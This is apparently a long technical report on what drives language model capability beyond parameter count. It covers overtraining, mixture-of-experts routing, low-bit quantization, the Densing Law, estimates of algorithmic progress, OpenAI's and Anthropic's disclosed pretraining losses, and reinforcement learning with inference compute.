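Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, used the published constants to calculate the best model size and training length for different levels of demand. If a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens, training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer saves 17% of the total compute. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of demand, the best choice is 13.6 billion parameters with 2.84 times the training text, which saves 28%. Overtraining saves little compute when demand is much lower. At 100 billion tokens, the best substitute for a 7-billion-parameter model still has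 6 billion parameters.

These calculations assume that a small model keeps learning when its developer trains it far beyond the usual length. Some researchers had suspected that models below a critical size, around 30% of the Chinchilla optimum, could never catch up, however much text they were trained on. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Their smallest model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones were still improving at the longest lengths the budget allowed, up to 1,000. But the formula, when fitted only to runs of ordinary length, overestimated how quickly the models would improve. Savings calculated from the published constants are therefore probably too high for heavily overtrained models.

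Even if the formula were exact, overtraining would have diminishing returns. An 8-billion-parameter model has a size penalty of 0.175, which no amount of text can remove. Training Llama 3 8B on ten times as much text, 150 trillion tokens, would lower its predicted loss by about 0.04, and finding that much good text would be hard. Using the same extra compute to train a model with ten times as many parameters would lower the predicted loss by about 0.095, but that model would need ten times as much compute to run.

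### Why the leading models shrank in 2023 and 2024

Overtraining is a large part of why the leading models became smaller after GPT-4. Until early 2023, according to Erdil, developers chose a model's size mainly to minimise the compute needed to train it. The surge in users after ChatGPT and GPT-4 then made running the models a major cost. Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, for example, are the same size, but Meta raised the training text from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, so the training compute grew 7.5-fold.

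Chinchilla also led developers to build smaller models, but for a different reason. Those who had followed Kaplan and colleagues were building models too large for their training budgets, so a one-time correction made sense even if they had no users to serve.

Erdil also gives long reasoning as a reason to use smaller models. If a model writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every token it shows the user, a speed that once comfortably kept up with a reader becomes annoyingly slow, and each answer costs about eleven times as much. A smaller model reduces both problems. Laboratories were also starting to use compute to generate training text, which adds to the training budget without requiring a larger model, and for distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

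He didn't expect the shrinkage to last. He argued that a bigger model would make better use of a large reasoning budget, because a small one might fail to stay coherent over a long text or miss the patterns that hard problems depend on. In December 2024 he gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. The closed laboratories haven't disclosed enough to show whether he was right. No open-weight model passed GPT-4's supposed 1.8 trillion parameters until Kimi K3 in July 2026, and K3 could grow so large only because most of its parameters are idle at any one moment.

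### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a dense model's layer with several, called experts, and a router that selects among them for each token.

The router is a small set of learned numbers. It multiplies each token's vector by these numbers to get one score for each expert. The model then runs the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those that scored higher. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model uses two per token. It runs only the first two and combines their outputs in the proportions 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts.

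Many designs also include one or more shared experts that process every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with both shared and routed experts. In the model's first few layers, a fixed formula instead of a learned router assigns each token to experts according to the token's number in the vocabulary.

If routing sends most tokens to a few experts during training, the others learn little, and the model behaves as though it had fewer parameters. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) describe a common remedy, which they refined for their experiments at Amazon. After each training step, the software slightly raises the selection scores of experts that received too few tokens and lowers those of experts that received too many. These corrections affect which experts run but not how much weight each expert's output gets, because the software leaves them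 out when it combines the outputs.

The active parameter count includes the selected experts, the shared experts, and the parts of the model that every token passes through, such as attention. Kimi K2 selects 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, or 2.1%, but by the figures in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), it uses 3.1% of its parameters for each token. The share is higher because some parameters outside those 384 experts are always in use.

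The compute rules from earlier apply to the active parameter count. GPT-3, which is dense, needs 350 billion FLOP per token. Mistral Large 4 has about six times as many parameters in total but uses only 49 billion per token, so it needs 2 × 49 billion = 98 billion FLOP, or 28% as much compute. Franzen lists Mistral's previous large model, Large 3, at 675 billion parameters, with 41 billion active. From Large 3 to Large 4, the total rose by about half, while compute per token rose by only a fifth.

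Idle parameters still take up memory because the next token may use them. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) likewise notes that adding experts takes almost no extra compute, but each one must be stored. The total count is thus a fair guide to how much hardware a model occupies, and the active count to how much arithmetic it does.

### What total and active parameters each contribute

Neither the total nor the active parameter count is enough to predict how well a sparse model will perform. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group to find out how much compute sparse designs save. They then tested their predictions on a sparse model with 17.5 billion total parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. It performed slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same 1 trillion tokens, and used less than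 a seventh of the compute. The sparse model therefore performed like a dense model with about seven times its active count, but only slightly more than a third of its total count. This ratio isn't fixed, because Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of sparse models grows with sparsity and with the training budget.

Researchers have extended the Chinchilla formula to cover sparse models. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, added terms for sparsity, the share of the experts that stay idle. Sarkar and colleagues built on that version and fitted it to models with up to 79 billion parameters:

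L = 0.313 + 8.46/N^0.105 + 88.3/D^0.207 + 0.183/s^0.125 + 0.712/(s^0.557 × N^0.170 × G^0.951)

Here N is the total parameter count, s is the share of parameters active for each token, and G measures how finely the developer has divided the experts. The first three terms have the same form as Chinchilla's, and the last two are penalties that grow as the active share shrinks.

For a model with 20 billion total parameters, 1 billion of them active, and G = 4, doubling the total to 40 billion while keeping 1 billion active lowers the predicted loss by about 0.020 and adds almost no arithmetic per token. Doubling the active count to 2 billion while keeping the total at 20 billion lowers the predicted loss by about 0.028 but doubles the arithmetic per token. This difference helps explain why developers with plenty of memory have increased total counts while holding active counts down.

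Abnar and colleagues found that, at a fixed compute budget, loss kept falling as models became sparser, and the best models had more total parameters and fewer active ones. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the same budget covers more training tokens. If memory limits the total size, though, a model can be so sparse that it does too little computation per token.

Hardware also limits how sparse a model can usefully be. Chips work efficiently when they process many tokens together, but in a very sparse model each expert may receive only a handful. The chips also lose time sending tokens to whichever machine holds the right expert. Sarkar and colleagues calculated what four servers with Nvidia B200 chips could train in five days. Counting arithmetic alone, the best model under their formula was the sparsest in its range, with 98.5% of the parameters idle. But the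 servers could not deliver the required compute for any model with more than 96% idle, and the best model within that limit had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model could reach in the same five days.

All these formulas predict loss, but two models with equal loss can still differ in what they do well. Abnar and colleagues found that models with equal loss scored similarly on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, regardless of sparsity, but that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. They suspected that the sparser models did too little computation per token, and found that writing out intermediate steps helped sparse models more than dense ones.

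Other experiments had similar results. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) tested models on finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points. Adding experts did not reliably help, and the active parameter count predicted scores better than the total. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that among models with the same training loss, those with more active compute reasoned more accurately. Memorisation improved with the total parameter count. The paper also found that reasoning suffered when a model had too few training tokens per parameter, so adding experts without adding training text can lower the loss but make reasoning worse.

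These models were small, and most of the tests did not allow long reasoning. It is uncertain whether the active parameter count still limits reasoning in a model with over a trillion parameters and extensive post-training.

### Storing parameters in fewer bits

A computer stores every parameter in a fixed number of bits. Llama 3's developers, like most at the time, trained with 16 bits per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. The same model takes up 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

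Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.2337 is stored as 0.2. In practice, the software keeps a scaling factor for each small group of weights, so that the 16 values cover that group's range. A quantized model has as many parameters as before, and it often runs faster because the chips have less data to read from memory. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), which compares published measurements, reports that 4-bit weights make a model 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast when a chip serves one request at a time.

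Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers reduces accuracy very little. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) found that an 8-bit floating-point format lost essentially no accuracy, while an 8-bit integer format lost 1 to 3% per task on average. With careful rounding, 4-bit weights did about as well as the 8-bit integers. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, a more recent comparison, found similar results. Its 8-bit models stayed within 0.77 points of the originals on MMLU, and its 4-bit models lost between 0.43 and 1.43. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the 4-bit models lost up to about 4 points, so an average over easy tests can hide some of the loss.

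Below 4 bits, the losses become serious. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports results for Mixtral 8x7B, a sparse model from Mistral AI:

| Bits per expert parameter | Memory | Average score on eight tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.8 GB | 72.7 | 67.9 |
| 3 | 19.3 GB | 70.9 | 64.8 |
| 2 | 13.1 GB | 58.7 | 42.8 |

At 3 bits, the model kept nearly all its ability while using a fifth of the memory. Going from 3 bits to 2 lowered its MMLU score by 22 points. The researchers recovered some of that loss by giving more bits to the experts most sensitive to rounding and fewer to the rest, which raised the score to 50.3 with the average still at 2 bits.

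How much rounding harms a model also depends on how long its developer trained it. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues trained 465 small models and then rounded their weights. The damage grew with the number of training tokens per parameter, and grew exponentially as they removed bits. Their explanation is that a longer-trained model has packed more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. For a small enough model at low enough precision, further training eventually made the rounded model worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached the same conclusion with a different family of models at 2, 3 and 4 bits. These results suggest that rounding does more harm to heavily trained models such as Llama 3 8B, which had nearly 2,000 training tokens per parameter, and that it may cancel some of what a developer saves by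 overtraining.

Developers can avoid much of this damage by training in low precision from the start, so that the model learns to tolerate the rounding. Kumar and colleagues describe the effect of low-precision weights with an effective parameter count:

effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

P is the number of bits per weight, and γ is a constant that measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The effective count is close to N when P is large and falls towards zero as P shrinks. Replacing N with the effective count in the Chinchilla formula gives the predicted loss of the low-precision model. An 8-bit model with twice as many parameters as a 16-bit model takes about the same resources to run, and Kumar and colleagues' formula predicts a lower loss for the 8-bit model.

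They estimated that 7 or 8 bits would be the best precision for training and that going below 4 would require disproportionately large models. But *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) later found that their formula fitted badly for low-bit floating-point formats, which newer chips support. *QuEST* (2025) kept the idea of an effective count but, with a better training method, put the best trade-off at about 4 bits.

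Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has since worked at a much larger scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed slightly above that of an 8-bit version, but its scores on most tasks were barely lower. Some parts of a model still seem to need more bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) tested models with 8 and 30 billion parameters and found that they stayed accurate only when selected layers were kept in higher precision.

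Developers mix precisions within one model. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a model with 284 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active, that stores its routed experts in 4 bits and most of its other weights in 8. At 16 bits throughout, it would fill 568 gigabytes, as much as a model with over a trillion parameters at 4 bits. A parameter in an expert takes half as much space as one in an attention step, but both count equally toward the published total of 284 billion.

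## How better algorithms, data and distillation raise capability at a fixed size

Two models with the same parameter count, precision and number of training tokens can still differ a good deal in capability. One developer may have used a better architecture, chosen better text, or had the model learn from a stronger one. Researchers measure this kind of progress by fixing a level of performance and tracking the resources needed to reach it. Measures of capability density track how small a model can reach that level, while estimates of algorithmic progress track how little training compute is needed.

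### Capability density and the Densing Law

A group at Tsinghua University introduced the measure in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). It divides an equivalent size by an actual size:

capability density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

The equivalent size comes from two fitted curves. The group trained reference models of different sizes in the same way and used them to fit a curve from size to loss. A second, S-shaped curve goes from loss to benchmark score. Reading both curves backwards converts any model's score into a loss, and that loss into the size of the reference model that would have reached it. If a score of 54% corresponds to 4 billion parameters, a model that scores 54% with 2 billion parameters has a density of 2, and one that needs 8 billion has a density of 0.5. Different reference models would give different densities,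 so densities are comparable only when they come from the same curves.

The group then took the densest models available at each date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their density:

ln(maximum density) = A × time + B

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that the original fit, which covered 29 open-source base models, showed density doubling about every 3.3 months. The figure now in common use is about 3.5 months, which means density grows nearly 11-fold a year. If that is right, a score that required 100 billion parameters would require about 9 billion a year later.

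Some models have needed even fewer parameters than the Densing Law predicts. Seven months after Meta released LLaMA-65B, Mistral 7B matched it on the Epoch Capabilities Index with about a ninth of the parameters, whereas the law predicts a quarter. But the trend can't continue indefinitely. After five years at the law's rate, a model with 1.2 million parameters would match one with 175 billion.

The exact rate is doubtful for several reasons. If benchmark questions have leaked into the training text, they raise a model's score and therefore its density, and later models have had more chances to be trained on them. The S-shaped curve is also nearly flat at the top, so a small error in a high score greatly changes the equivalent size. If reference models with 50 and 100 billion parameters score 90% and 92%, an error of two points doubles the equivalent size. A line through the densest models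 also follows a few exceptional releases rather than the typical one. Finally, the law does not hold for every ability, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no such trend in the recall of facts.

Density also rises when developers train a model for longer, so some of its increase over time comes from overtraining. Suppose all the reference models had been trained on 1 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla formula with its published constants, a reference model would need about 82 billion parameters to match the predicted loss of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. That gives Llama 3 8B a density of about 10 without any improvement in algorithms or data. With the corrected constants, the equivalent size is about 23 billion parameters and the density is about 3.

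### Estimates of how fast compute needs fall

Studies of algorithmic progress avoid this problem by measuring training compute, which depends on both parameters and tokens. The best-known early estimate is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by a team largely from Epoch AI. It used over 200 results on two standard test texts, from models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold saving each year.

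Ho and colleagues later used the ECI instead of loss. They combined frontier models' capability scores with data on training compute, and estimated statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. They concluded that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, halving every 4.6 months.

The faster figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress in pretraining has sped up. A benchmark score reflects everything a developer did to the model, including post-training, whereas loss on a test text reflects mostly pretraining. The index also shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it generally.

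Both estimates model an algorithmic improvement as a constant multiplier on compute, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small training run should also halve it for a large one. This is wrong for the most important improvement of the period.

### Savings that grow with scale

The 2024 estimate implied that algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) first tested the main innovations in small models and took estimates for the rest from the literature. They could explain less than a hundredfold gain.

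Most of the missing gain came from the transformer. Before it, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model at a range of compute budgets. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 on their adjusted scale, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 2.5. Because the transformer's advantage grew with compute, tests using only small runs would have made it look modest.

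The gap widens because the two loss curves have different slopes. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−a for an LSTM and as C^−b for a transformer, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer, divided by the compute the transformer used, then grows as:

LSTM compute / transformer compute ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

If b were 1.2 times a, every tenfold increase in the transformer's budget would multiply its advantage by 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

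Other improvements did behave like simple multipliers. Switching from an older, simpler optimiser to Adam, the one most developers use, cut the compute needed by about the same factor at small and large compute budgets. So did updating an early transformer to a modern design.

These results complicate the claim that better algorithms can replace size. Some savings, such as those from a better optimiser, help developers at any scale. But the largest recorded saving helped developers with large budgets much more, so part of the progress that earlier estimates credit to algorithms came from growth in compute. Progress for small models has therefore been slower than those estimates suggest, and a figure such as "six times a year" should be given with the scale it applies to.

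Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many useful algorithms emerge only at new scales, so algorithmic progress could slow a good deal if training runs stop growing. He doesn't treat this as settled, and counts the fact that METR foresaw no bottleneck as evidence against it.

### Filtering, synthetic text and distillation

Developers can also improve a model by changing its training data. Most web text is repetitive, badly written or of little use, and a page of advertising takes as much compute to train on as a page of a textbook.

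A common way to filter out the worse pages is to have a language model rate a sample of documents, train a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and run that classifier over the whole collection. *Meta-rater* (2025) scored documents for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, along with existing measures of quality. It then trained many small models on differently weighted selections to learn which mix of scores gave the lowest loss. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the resulting selection learned about twice as fast as one trained on randomly chosen text, and its average benchmark score was 3.23 points higher. But a strict filter may discard nine tenths of a collection, which makes it hard to find enough text to train a small model on 15 trillion tokens.

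Synthetic data helps with the shortage. A model rewrites existing pages in forms that are easier to learn from, such as questions and answers or short lessons. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, tested this in *BeyondWeb* (2025). A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of the company's rewritten text outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from Cosmopedia, an older synthetic collection. This comparison somewhat overstates the new data's advantage, because Cosmopedia was not the strongest alternative. The gain over a better one from Nvidia was at most 2.6 points averaged over 14 benchmarks, about half the gain over Cosmopedia.

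Distillation gives a small model, the student, more to learn from than ordinary text, which shows only which token came next. A larger model, the teacher, supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary. When the next word is "river", the student also learns that "stream" would have been nearly as good and that "ladder" would have made no sense.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of further training the same 8-billion-parameter model, which initially scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. Distillation, in which the model wrote its own answers while a larger Qwen model guided it token by token, raised the score to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours.

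The 1,800 hours, however, don't include the compute used to train the teacher. Training on synthetic text written by a large model similarly relies on compute that was used to train that model. Small models have improved partly by learning from large ones, so counting only the student's training overstates how far compute needs have fallen.

### OpenAI's loss series

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer the closed laboratories' progress in pretraining from finished products, whose performance also depends on everything done after pretraining. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding advances in AI (Pachocki, 2026).

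The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase. A public text would be less useful because a model may have seen it in training. OpenAI staff had already explained this choice when they discussed GPT-4.5. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, they said the internal codebase was their best held-out test because it is "not out there".

The losses below come from overfeed.news's *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (geometric mean) the model gave to the correct next token.

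| Model | Date | Loss | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

These small differences in loss apply to every token of a long program, and Pachocki associates them with large changes in ability. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

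Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than GPT-4's after almost three years. OpenAI's products became far more capable in those years, and the blog attributes this gain almost entirely to post-training and reasoning.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted the series with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The speed-up ranges from roughly four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

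At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four months. That would put Pachocki's window in early 2027. But the steeper line is based on less than a year of data, and whether it will continue depends on what caused it.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

The break could be partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary produces fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so GPT-4o's loss per token would look worse than it should. This could make the trend before 2026 look flatter than it was, but it can't explain the fall during 2026, long after the tokenizer changed. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected an artefact, and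 OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

Anthropic's figures make it less likely that the steepening is purely an artefact. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. An unreleased model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.225, a fall of about 0.04 a year since April. Anthropic used different test text, so its losses can't be compared with OpenAI's, but its trend also steepened in 2026. METR considers the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling more steadily beforehand.

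*gw's Shortform*, by the forum user gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. The company then solved the problem, applied the two years of accumulated research at once in a model code-named Spud, around March 2026, and then ran larger training runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as the result of two years of research, and its date fits METR's breakpoint well.

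If gw is right, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and a long-run average is a better guide to the future. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.149 in about 3.7 years, or 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice METR's slope for the earlier years but about a quarter of its slope for 2026. If the pace of research has instead seen a lasting increase, perhaps because AI now does much of the work, the steep line could continue.

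Knowing the training compute for each model would help tell these explanations apart. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. If larger runs caused the break, the 2026 models should lie further along the same curve as the earlier ones. If better methods caused it, they should lie below that curve. Even then, it would take a few more models to show whether the better methods came from a backlog or from faster research. Losses on other private texts would settle most of the doubts about measurement.

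Capability scores did not jump at the same time, which is also puzzling. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. Growth in the best ECI score had nearly doubled earlier, in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at that point.

On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed a possible reason. They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves. The balance between this skill and loss has shifted over time in OpenAI's models, and both indices let a model write at length before it answers. One way to test the hypothesis would be to compare old and new models with a fixed limit on output length,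 which would remove much of the advantage of models that use long outputs well.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). That figure includes post-training (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms.

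As someone pointed out in a reply to backslashN, the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. The statement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's best model was cheap to train.

Even so, the ceiling is low by the standards of earlier models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND rule. A Claude model just under 10²⁶ FLOP used less than three times as much. But if Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly reduction in the compute needed held for two years, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would achieve what 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have in 2024, about a hundred times the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B. Comparing the two models by training compute alone leaves out this 36-fold gain in efficiency.

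机器之心 reports that Kaplan went further, suggesting that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A laboratory with few chips could not stay at the frontier just by keeping its final run small.

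The disclosure also gives little indication of how large the Claude models are. If all 10²⁶ FLOP went into pretraining, they could train a model with about 900 billion active parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or one with about 90 billion at 2,000. Total parameters could be many times higher in either case. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model in the world, may well have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. With 104 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that figure, more than ten times as many as Llama 3 8B was trained on.

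## How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raise capability without a larger model

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 is much more capable. Kaplan used this pair in his December 2026 post to show how much of a model's capability pretraining loss doesn't measure. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on anything OpenAI did after pretraining, so most of the 15.5-point difference presumably came from post-training and from the long reasoning that o1 writes before it answers.

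A model with a lower loss can be less capable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. The table gives these figures and a similar series from Anthropic, as 机器之心 reports them, next to Epoch AI's own scores from September 2026. The OpenAI losses are not comparable with the Claude losses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
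| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

Kaplan was arguing against limits based on loss alone, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI's public index shows nearly the same gaps, with o1 13.9 points above GPT-4o and o3 9.4 points above GPT-4.5. The 90% intervals don't overlap in either pair. By the index's formula, moving from GPT-4o's score to o1's raises the expected ARC-AGI result from 3% to 36%.

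Comparing Claude models helps separate the effects of better training from those of longer reasoning. The October 2024 version, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, answered directly, as its predecessor did, so it gained its 3 or 4 points without long reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length, and Epoch AI tested it with up to 64,000 reasoning tokens. Its further gain of about 7.5 points therefore reflects both new training and more inference compute.

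Newer models show the same pattern. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, yet Epoch AI scores them at 137.6 and 158.7. On Anthropic's index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 with a loss of 0.243, while an unreleased model from August 2026 scores 175.8 despite a lower loss of 0.238. Loss still matters, though. The Anthropic model with the lowest loss, unreleased and from November 2026, also has the highest score, 186.3.

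### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning starts with a pretrained model and a collection of problems whose answers software can check. One round of training has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight. Software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program scores each answer. For a mathematics problem it compares the final number with the known solution, and for a programming problem it runs a set of tests. A correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
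3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that every token in an above-average answer becomes slightly more likely, and every token in a below-average answer slightly less likely.

The next round uses new problems and the adjusted model, which has as many weights as before.

DeepSeek's version of the third step uses this formula:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the scores

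If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.6. Each of the rare correct answers therefore changes the weights more than each of the common wrong ones. If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers look for problems that the model solves some of the time.

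The method is crude because every token in an answer gets the same credit. If a correct solution contains a useless step, that round of training will make the step more likely too. But over many thousands of answers, useful steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, and the effects on useless steps average out.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason without human-written reasoning to copy. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Zero from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and it rechecked its work more often, because longer and more careful answers were more often correct.

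Reinforcement learning works less well where results are hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. Gains on an index built largely from automatically scored benchmarks may therefore overstate progress on work that calls for judgement.

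### How inference compute buys accuracy

A model performs a fixed number of steps for each token, one pass through its layers. If a problem needs more steps, the model can't solve it within a single token. Writing out intermediate results avoids this limit, because each new token can draw on everything already written. A model that multiplies two six-digit numbers this way has to get only one small calculation right at a time, and it can go back and correct mistakes.

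By the 2N rule, a dense model with 200 billion parameters uses 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. One with 2 trillion parameters uses the same amount to write 1,000 tokens. A developer can therefore use a given amount of compute per question to run a larger model or to generate longer answers. Longer answers also take more time, because the model writes tokens one at a time. At 100 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take more than three minutes.

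Repeated sampling avoids the wait, because a developer can generate many answers at once. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one correct answer but use ten times the computation. The extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer. Tests can do this for a program, and a proof checker can do it for a formal proof. For other questions, software can take the most common answer. Guo and colleagues found that a vote among 64 answers raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 71.0% to 86.7%. Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake most of the time, because more samples make that mistake more likely to win the vote.

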